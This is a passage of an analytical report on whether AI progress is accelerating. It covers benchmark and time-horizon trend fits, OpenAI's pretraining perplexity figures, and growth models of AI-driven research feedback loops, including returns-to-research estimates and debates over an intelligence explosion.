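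On three of the measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions overall, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. Because the time horizon is measured on a logarithmic scale, two lines there mean a faster exponential, not a superexponential. But several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Epoch still found a speed-up when it prepared the data in other ways, including one meant to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

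The two-line model relied partly on hindsight. Epoch fitted the lines without the later scores, but it chose to separate reasoning models after their strong results were known. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line. Choosing a break date from the data causes a similar problem, because an analyst who tries enough dates will find one that improves on a straight line even when the differences are noise. Epoch's method for finding a bend penalises the extra complexity, which reduces that risk but does not remove it.

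Saturation could bias the test in the other direction, making a real acceleration look like steady progress. When the best models solve nearly everything on a benchmark, further improvement barely raises their scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a general problem, with progress outpacing the evaluations meant to measure it.

### Hilton's objection to superexponential fits

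Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, has argued that it is unreasonable to give even 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons or similar recent measurements. His argument sets aside any feedback from AI speeding up AI research.

METR's own comparison of curves supports him. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. An exponential has two unknowns, a starting level and a doubling time. A superexponential adds at least one more, the rate at which the doubling time shrinks, and version 1.1 has only 11 record-setting models to estimate it from. The scores since 2024 are good evidence that the doubling time has shortened, but much weaker evidence that it is still shrinking.

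The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, largely accepted the point about the data. One of its authors replied that existing measurements do little to distinguish an exponential from a superexponential. The group gives weight to the superexponential mainly for conceptual reasons. People seem to have general skills that let them carry out projects of almost any length, and an AI that acquired those skills should find each further doubling in project length easier. Todd similarly argues that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months.

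Hilton doesn't accept the argument, and a reader of Todd's article raised a good objection. A junior programmer who becomes reliable on tasks of several weeks doesn't necessarily become as good as a senior one at planning a years-long project. Longer projects seem to call for judgement that shorter ones don't teach. AI Futures itself doubts the related argument that an AI better than people at everything must have an infinite time horizon. METR grades success in absolute terms, so such a system could still fail at very long tasks, as people do.

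Neither side therefore relies on the measurements to show that growth is superexponential. They disagree about how skills carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones.

### Why the pace may have changed

Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers began using more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for producing good outputs, and more compute for each answer. Both changes can raise the growth rate for a while without raising it permanently.

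*METR Time Horizons* argues that reinforcement learning sped up progress only temporarily. While reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, companies could increase that share and so scale it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The essay forecast a return to horizons doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have. The ECI showed no such slowdown by June 2026, though the forecast period has not ended.

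Spending more on each answer has a similar limit. One simple method is to generate many answers and check whether any of them is correct. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* finds that with this method, spending must grow exponentially to raise the success rate steadily between about 20% and 80%. Some of the progress on the ECI and METR's chart may have come from higher spending, since neither compares models at equal cost per task.

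A single large model can also make progress appear to accelerate. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much bigger model. If Anthropic increased training compute unusually sharply, it made this progress sooner than it otherwise would have, and it can't repeat an increase of that size every few months.

The gains may also be narrower than they appear from the scores. The three measures on which Epoch found a speed-up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies have deliberately trained their models to do better. WeirdML showed no speed-up. Epoch suggests that this may be because recent training has not focused on working without tools and with as few attempts as WeirdML allows, but it also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break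 reliably. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025, and their topics were public. A developer could have trained on similar tasks without meaning to influence the results.

Naam compares the benchmarks with OpenAI's records of how its models perform on the company's own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, the models succeeded without help 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and they did no better in July than over the whole period. Naam's November article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the length of task they could complete at that rate grew from June to October, but far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. But researchers decide which tasks to give a model and may give it harder ones as it improves, which would hide some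 of the progress. The comparison is better evidence that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work than that progress in real work has stalled.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to follow instructions or to reason. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes judging progress by the log-perplexity of the model at this stage. This is its average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one:

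log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measures the score on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model scored about 0.76, and Pachocki writes that this model began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37% and the later model 47%.

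The improvement was very uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. It then improved sharply, starting with GPT-5.3. OpenAI describes a "steep acceleration in 2026". It attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, but says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

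The timing doesn't match the other two series. Benchmark scores began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's pretraining was almost flat by this measure. Pretraining improved rapidly in 2026, but the ECI kept rising at about the same rate. The 2024 mismatch supports the view that reasoning and other later stages of training drove that year's speed-up, because reasoning at length doesn't lower a model's perplexity. The steady rise in the ECI in 2026 may mean that better pretraining took over as the gains from reasoning became harder to find, since capability can improve steadily while one source of progress slows and another speeds up. It may also mean that the benefits of better pretraining had not yet reached the released models, or that the benchmarks could not measure them.

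The shape itself may be misleading. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden a real improvement during the flat stretch. The change in tokens would not explain the drop in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but doubts.

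Log-perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but the floor's value is unknown. If it were 0.3, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error. If it were 0.6, the same step would remove about half. OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in capability as models approach the floor, so capability could accelerate even while log-perplexity falls more slowly.

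### What the public data establish

Several measures show a speed-up in 2024, and the finding holds under reasonable changes of method, at least for programming and mathematics. The evidence for further acceleration is much weaker. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR has estimated that Anthropic has been improving its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but that figure includes models the company had not released. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and no other change in the rate.

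More data will help distinguish steady from accelerating progress, but slowly. Extending Epoch's straight line gives a best ECI score of about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. If the slope kept rising, as in the steadily steepening example above, the score would be about 175, which is inside that interval. The two predictions would not differ clearly until some time in 2027.

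## When does a feedback loop make progress accelerate?

The public measurements fit more than one curve, so the case for continuing acceleration depends on the process behind AI progress, above all on how strong its feedback is. When outside inputs are fixed, progress accelerates only if a 1% gain in the technology raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues derive this condition by adding AI to a model of research without AI.

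### Research without AI

The economist Charles Jones published the starting model in 1995. In it, new improvements depend on how much research labour there is and on how far the technology has already come. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, L the amount of research labour, and A' the amount by which A grows per year. A common form of the model is

A' = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponents are elasticities. Each gives the percentage change in A' caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other held fixed. The exponent λ is usually 1 or less, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Past discoveries can give researchers better tools, but they also use up the easy ideas, and β is the net effect of the two.

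The growth rate of the technology is A'/A. If A rises by 1% and A' rises by less than 1%, this ratio falls and growth slows. This happens whenever β is above zero, so a research staff of fixed size improves the technology by a smaller and smaller percentage each year. Steady growth requires a growing staff, and the growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of L. If λ/β is one half, a staff that doubles every year doubles A every two years.

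### Adding AI to the model

In Jones's model, people do all the research. Once AI systems contribute, better algorithms lead to more capable AI, which helps find even better algorithms. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this as an expanding research workforce.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "core feedback loop" for the process in which algorithmic efficiency raises capability, and capability speeds up new improvements in efficiency. Suppose that 1% more efficiency gives 0.5% more capability, and that 1% more capability gives 1% more new improvements per year. A 1% gain in efficiency then raises the rate of improvement by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5%. The two elasticities, 0.5 and 1, multiply because the output of the first link is the input to the second. If capability did not speed up research, efficiency gains would not raise the rate of improvement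 through this loop, however much they raised capability.

The direct effect of past discoveries on new ones is still there. Suppose its elasticity is 0.4. A 1% gain in efficiency now raises the rate of improvement by 0.4% directly and by 0.5% through more capable AI, or 0.9% altogether. Effects that arrive by separate routes add up, at least for small changes. The total elasticity is therefore

E = e₁ + e₂ × e₃

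where e₁ is the direct effect of past discoveries, e₂ is the effect of efficiency on capability, and e₃ is the effect of capability on new improvements. Progress accelerates by itself when E is above 1. With a total of 0.9 it still slows down, although AI is helping. If e₃ rose from 1 to 1.5, the total would be 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 and progress would accelerate, even though neither loop reaches 1 alone.

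The same condition can be written as a ratio:

(e₂ × e₃) / (1 − e₁) > 1

The numerator is the strength of the core loop, and the denominator is how quickly research gets harder, which is β in Jones's model. In the example, the ratio rises from 0.83 to 1.25. Progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, but only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty does. A rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loop is currently below the threshold but getting stronger.

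### Below, at and above the threshold

The simplest equation with a total elasticity of E is

A' = A^E

The table shows its solution when A starts at 1 and t is the time in years.

| | E = 0.5 (slowing) | E = 1 (exponential) | E = 1.5 (accelerating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | (1 + t/2)² | eᵗ | 1 / (1 − t/2)² |
| After 3 months | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| After 1 year | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| After 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

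All three curves start with the same growth rate. After three months, the highest is about 3% above the lowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Yet less than two years later, one of them reaches infinity. Early data on the level of a technology are therefore very little help in determining which case applies.

The difference is clearer in the doubling times. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − E) times as long as the one before, which is 41% longer when E is 0.5 and 29% shorter when E is 1.5. A curve whose doublings each take 10% less time, like the one at the start of this report, needs an E of only about 1.15. But when E is just above 1, the acceleration takes a long time to show. If E were 1.05, the curve would reach infinity after 20 years, but after two years it would be only 11% ahead of the exponential.

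### Why full automation does not settle the matter

Full automation of research would not guarantee acceleration, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows what the outcome depends on. If AI supplies all the labour and computing power is fixed, the amount of labour is proportional to efficiency, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of L in Jones's equation gives

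A' ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent is above 1 only if λ is greater than β.

Suppose every doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, and that they do not duplicate one another's work. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 75% as long (1.5/2), and progress accelerates. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the last, it takes 50% longer (3/2), and progress slows down even though AIs do all the research.

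The calculation also assumes that a method which reduces the compute needed to train AI reduces the compute needed to run it by the same proportion, but some methods reduce only one of the two. It includes only gains in the number of AI researchers. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

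Acceleration does not require full automation either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides AI research into many tasks that can only partly replace one another. AI can do some of them, and people do the rest. The number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed. As the technology improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks but never reaches zero, and each unit of computing power does more work on the other tasks.

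Progress accelerates only if both kinds of improvement are fast enough. If AI became cheaper to run but learned no new tasks, the tasks that still needed humans would limit progress. With Tadepalli's value for how easily tasks replace one another, unlimited computing power would multiply research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them. If AI instead learned new tasks without becoming cheaper to run, its developers would have to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks.

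Tadepalli turns this into two conditions:

λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here β and λ have the same roles as before, but A now stands for the general level of AI technology. A 1% rise in A increases the work done per unit of computing power by η% and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily tasks replace one another. Exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other. Both hold in 49% of his simulations, and the efficiency condition is usually harder to meet.

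Progress can therefore accelerate while people still do part of the research. In this model, however, the acceleration lasts only if their share keeps shrinking. If it stayed at 10%, research output could never pass the 370-fold limit, and the acceleration would end.

### Temporary spurts

The elasticities need not stay constant, and the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect are one result. They give the example of two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

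1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI improves only A₂. Suppose each process initially costs 50. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts its cost to 5 and the total from 100 to 55, so overall efficiency rises by 82%. Making it infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency, because the first process would still cost 50.

The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to A₂ is the second process's share of the cost, which starts at 50% and falls to 9% after the tenfold improvement. The loop is strongest at the start and weakens because AI improves the only process it can. Progress would speed up again only if AI began to improve the other process or someone found a way to avoid it.

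A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. If the programs that carry out a chip's basic calculations already use 50% of its capacity, researchers can at most double their efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of model.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a spurt of progress that ends as the ideas within a whole approach to AI run out. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, which is essentially the ratio derived above. Only AI contributions that survive testing and end up in the next model count towards the feedback. As capability nears the limit of the approach, research becomes so hard that the ratio falls towards zero. A new approach can raise the limit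 and start another spurt.

Feedback can bring a capability forward by years without causing a runaway process. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the ratio rises only modestly above 1, then drops back below it before AI reaches a marker he labels artificial general intelligence. The feedback still cuts the time to that marker from 24 years to about 13. Even in a scenario where the ratio never reaches 1, the time falls to about 21 years. Burtsev chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates.

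Nobody knows how long a real spurt would last. METR's researchers say it could end for several reasons, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Revenue and shared discoveries

The loops described so far involve only research. Cunningham and colleagues add economic loops, in which revenue from AI pays for computing power and data. Some of the computing power trains larger models, which raises capability directly. The rest runs experiments and AI systems that do research, both of which help find better algorithms. Economic activity also produces training data.

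With several inputs building up at once, the general test uses a table of how strongly each one speeds up the growth of every other. Progress accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue, a measure of how much the loops amplify a change when they act together, is above 1. Under the paper's assumptions this reduces to another sum:

core loop ratio + loops through training compute and data + loops through research compute > 1

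In the weaker example above, the core loop ratio was 0.83, too low for the research loop alone to accelerate progress. If the two economic terms came to 0.1 each, the total would be 1.03, which is enough. The economic loop through training compute could accelerate progress even with unchanged algorithms, if 1% more capability brought in enough revenue to buy more than another 1% of capability.

The formula assumes that computing power and data build up in proportion to output. AI companies do not quite fit this assumption, because they pay for much of their computing power with money raised from investors based on expected revenue. Their spending can therefore exceed what their current models earn, or fall while revenue is rising if investors lose confidence.

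Discoveries also spread between companies. Burtsev shows that the industry can be above the threshold even when every company in it is below. If three companies each have an internal ratio of 0.6, and a gain at any one of them contributes another 0.25 at each of the others, the combined ratio is 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1. A company that measured only its own feedback would miss almost half of the effect and conclude that its progress could not accelerate by itself.

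### The effect of delay

In the equations above, a better algorithm speeds up research the moment someone finds it. In reality a company first has to train a new model, test it and put it to work. Burtsev adds this delay and finds that it leaves the threshold where it was but limits how fast gains can build on one another. If R is his ratio and τ is the length of the delay, an initial gain can grow at a rate of at most about

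(ln R) / τ

The gain can multiply by R about once per development cycle. If R is 1.25 and a cycle takes six months, the gain would take at least 19 months to double. More researchers or chips can bring growth closer to this limit, but only a higher R or a shorter cycle can raise it.

Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold. A company can advance quickly because it spends heavily, even with a ratio well below 1, and a system just above the threshold may look like ordinary growth for some time. So researchers cannot tell from a steep rise in benchmark scores whether the loop has crossed the threshold. They would have to measure how much each gain in capability helps to produce the next one, and compare that with how much harder the next one is to find.

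Delay also slows progress far above the threshold. If improvements on the table's accelerating curve (E = 1.5) take effect only every six months, A goes from 1 to 1.5, 2.4, 4.3 and 8.8. Growth still accelerates, from 50% in the first half-year to 104% in the fourth. But after two years A is only a little above the 7.4 of the undelayed exponential, whereas the original curve reaches infinity at that point.

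Ord proves in general that the curve cannot reach infinity on a finite date if each trip around the loop takes at least some fixed time. Only finitely many trips fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount. To reach infinity, the trips would have to keep getting shorter, with no lower limit, as they do in Solomonoff's calculation.

Ord thinks the time is very unlikely to shrink towards zero. Changing the software around a model may take seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened the slow steps, become exponential again at a much higher rate once those steps could not get any shorter, and finally level off. A hyperbola fitted to the period of acceleration would then not correctly predict the growth that followed.

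### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

Philosophers argued about the strength of this loop before economists tried to measure it. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), took up Good's idea that intelligent machines would design still more intelligent ones. His version depends on the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself. After 25 generations the machines would be about eleven times as intelligent as people, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

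A constant 10% gain per generation is exponential growth. For progress to accelerate over time, the generations must also become shorter, perhaps because more intelligent designers work faster. The thesis may also be false. Chalmers considered the possibility that a 10% gain yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, in which case the machines would never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who built the first one.

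Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that a fairly small advantage in design ability was enough for Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the same proportion holds through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are not the same thing.

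These criticisms of Chalmers's evidence are convincing. Thorstad also argues that the conclusion is probably false. He is attacking a strong claim, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thinks a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence. He expects several things to prevent it:

- Good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
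- A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to nothing but the rest can't shrink at all, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as the energy that a chip can take without overheating.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings and in measures of weather prediction.

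The fact that ideas get harder to find does not by itself show that AI progress will slow down. In the Jones model, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero, and full automation still leads to acceleration in some of those cases. Thorstad says his claim is about what a fixed amount of research produces, but in the feedback loop the amount of research grows because better AI supplies more of it. Drug research had no comparable loop, since a new medicine does not add many researchers to the search for the next one. To show that AI progress would slow down, Thorstad would need to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the supply of research.

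*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes a related distinction between work and time. Each comparable improvement can take more total work than the last and still arrive sooner if the resources for doing the work grow fast enough. Sunehag would not call this recursive self-improvement, a term he keeps for systems whose successors can make comparable improvements with less work. But a forecaster cares about when the improvements arrive.

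The evidence from chess depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, where strength is defined by the odds of winning. A steady rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad could fairly answer that anyone who prefers to measure progress by the odds must explain why that is the scale that matters for designing AI. Cunningham and colleagues' condition avoids this dispute because it does not depend on the scale chosen for capability.

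Bottlenecks are a more serious objection, and the economic models largely support Thorstad on this point. His algorithm example follows the same arithmetic as the growth spurt in which AI improves only one of two processes. However, efficiency might double several times before a bottleneck takes effect. This growth would fall far short of the singularity that Thorstad rejects, but it could still make a forecast based on steady progress wrong by several years.

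## Do improvements get harder to find faster than research effort grows?

Improvements to computer chips have become much harder to find, yet chip research has continued to produce large gains. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in fields from farming to semiconductors in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s.

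An 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period. The returns to research are the number of doublings of a technology that follow from one doubling of cumulative research effort. For chips, that number was about five, even though each researcher achieved far less than a researcher in 1971 did.

Denser chips did not add researchers in the same proportion, so chip progress did not keep speeding itself up. Better AI might add research effort in that proportion. In the simplest case, where AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the returns to research effort are above 1.

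### How to estimate the returns

Cunningham and colleagues divide one growth rate by another:

returns to research = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Both rates are natural logarithms of yearly growth factors, so a quantity that triples each year has a rate of ln 3, or 1.10. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so we can use either.

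Research effort combines staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that help with research. Its growth rate is the average of these inputs' growth rates, weighted by how much a company spends on each. The weights are based on spending because a company trying to get the most from its budget would buy each input until another dollar spent on any of them helped equally. If staff account for a third of the budget, 1% more staff then adds about a third of a per cent to research effort.

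The paper collects enough figures for a rough example. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If staff grow 2.5-fold and all other spending goes on compute that grows as fast as the chip stock, effort grows at

1/3 × ln 2.5 + 2/3 × ln 3.3 = 0.31 + 0.80 = 1.10

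which means that it triples each year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the returns are exactly 1.

Counting only staff would give 1.10/0.92, or about 1.2. The difference looks small, but in the simplest case it separates steady progress from acceleration.

The weights are also uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI for research, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An input growing that quickly can raise the growth rate of effort even if it takes only a small part of the budget. Total spending could measure effort instead, but it would need adjusting for prices, and no existing price index suits a budget in which compute rapidly gets cheaper while wages do not fall.

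The formula is exact only while efficiency grows at a constant rate. If that rate is rising, the ratio understates the returns, because the extra effort has not yet had its full effect.

### Estimates for software and AI

*Estimating idea production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares ways of estimating how research effort turns into new ideas, from simple ratios of growth rates to Bayesian statistics. Its examples range from productivity in the whole economy to software. When effort and results both grow smoothly, the data can be used to estimate the ratio between them but not to identify its causes, because duplicated research and increasingly hard problems produce the same pattern. The paper concludes that the methods still need more testing against data.

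Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, estimated the pace of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science. They compared it with growth in the number of human researchers in the field, which they used as a proxy for research effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts the returns above 1 and implies that full automation would lead to acceleration.

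Cunningham and colleagues read both studies as also finding that software progress would not accelerate without AI's help. The two findings are compatible because each improvement in software would increase the number of AI researchers, but not the number of human ones.

The weak point in Eth and Davidson's estimate is that it measures research effort by headcount. Compute for experiments grew quickly over the same years, and some of the progress they credit to researchers may have depended on it. In the example above, leaving out compute raised the estimated returns from 1 to 1.2.

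Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the returns to research effort are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. If the probability is spread evenly over that range on a log scale, the chance that the returns exceed 1 is about 58%. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson thought the most likely outcome was three years of AI progress in one year, and that ten years of progress in one year was possible.

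Those results also depend on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson based his estimate of that limit on interviews and calls it especially speculative. He has accepted that critics could reasonably argue for a much wider range, which would make a very large acceleration more likely. More generally, a range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes both progress that slows down and progress that speeds up very quickly, so a central value of 1.2 is weak support for either.

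*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noah Smith, 2026) reports a more recent estimate by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress took more resources than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith reasonably takes this to make an intelligence explosion less likely, but the chip figures show that ideas can get much harder to find while the returns stay well above 1.

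### Why estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 10 times a year

The numerator, algorithmic progress, is uncertain too. Researchers can rarely observe it directly, so they usually estimate how much extra training compute should have raised capability and attribute the rest of the gain to better algorithms. If a new model used half as much compute as outsiders think, its algorithms were twice as efficient as they think. By 2024, companies had largely stopped publishing compute figures, so estimates since then have been especially uncertain.

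In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, falling to roughly a third each year. Their uncertainty range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly reduction in compute by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3. They measured only pretraining, which leaves out most of what developers now do to a model afterwards.

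Later training can add substantially to the gains from pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an informal estimate from Anthropic that better prompting, tool use, synthetic data and similar methods give a further threefold gain each year, which makes ninefold when multiplied by the threefold gain from pretraining. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated a tenfold gain for all stages together in 2026. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) also tried to include every stage but estimated only a 3.5-fold gain, so the choice of stages explains only part of the spread.

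The level of capability chosen as the target also matters. The compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on its original task of predicting text fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Earlier work estimated the total gain from algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important inventions from that period on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Including other inventions described in the literature brought the explained gain to less than a hundredfold.

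Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The largest part came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with training compute. Allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold at the largest scale. Their results imply pretraining progress of about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest.

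The table shows what each estimate implies for the returns if research effort triples every year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
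| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Anson Ho | All stages | 10 times | 2.1 |

If gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a burst of automated research could also produce algorithms that existing computers are too small to use well. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. If compute is fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because compute is then the smaller number. Real gains are unlikely to stop so abruptly, but past progress was made while compute was growing fast, so it may overstate what better algorithms could do with a fixed supply of chips.

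### Fifteen per cent per point

Returns of 1 are enough for the simplest case, in which twice the efficiency means twice the research effort. Today people and compute still supply much of the effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much research effort rises when AI becomes one ECI point more capable. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

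returns to research × extra research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency

They set the returns at 1, with efficiency and effort both tripling each year. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of ECI points associated with each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Doubling compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same. The middle term must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

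The 15% can be derived more simply. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points a year, and research effort has had to triple to produce that gain, a logarithmic growth of 110%. Each point has therefore required about 15% more effort than the one before. For progress to sustain itself without more people or chips, each point must increase research effort by at least as much as the next one requires.

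Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was released in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Studies from the earlier model's time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point. The true figure per point is probably lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and gains on human tasks usually exceed gains in the whole research process.

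But 9% is an average, and the effect of AI seems to be growing. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last 4 points would have added 17%, which is above the threshold. To know whether the loop is strong enough now, we would need to measure the effect of the latest models separately.

The paper also suggests an estimate that doesn't rely on self-reports. Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply that one ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, a point then raises its total research effort by 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, it would have to spend between half and all of its budget that way. This suggests that the loop is still some way below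 the threshold, but the data come from two studies of earlier models, and Cunningham and colleagues regard them as out of date.

The threshold is also uncertain. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough for acceleration. But these numbers are inconsistent, because at 6.5 points per unit, that efficiency gain alone would add 15 points a year. This is slightly more than the total recent rise of about 14, so the rapid growth of training compute would have contributed nothing.

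If compute has kept growing about 4.5-fold a year, we can set the points per unit so that compute and algorithms together produce 14 points. The threshold is then about 19% if efficiency triples each year and 13% if it grows tenfold. The choice between 3 and 10 therefore matters much less than it first appears, provided that algorithms and compute contribute in the same way, but Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption. If better algorithms add only half as many points when compute is fixed, the paper's threshold doubles to about 31%.

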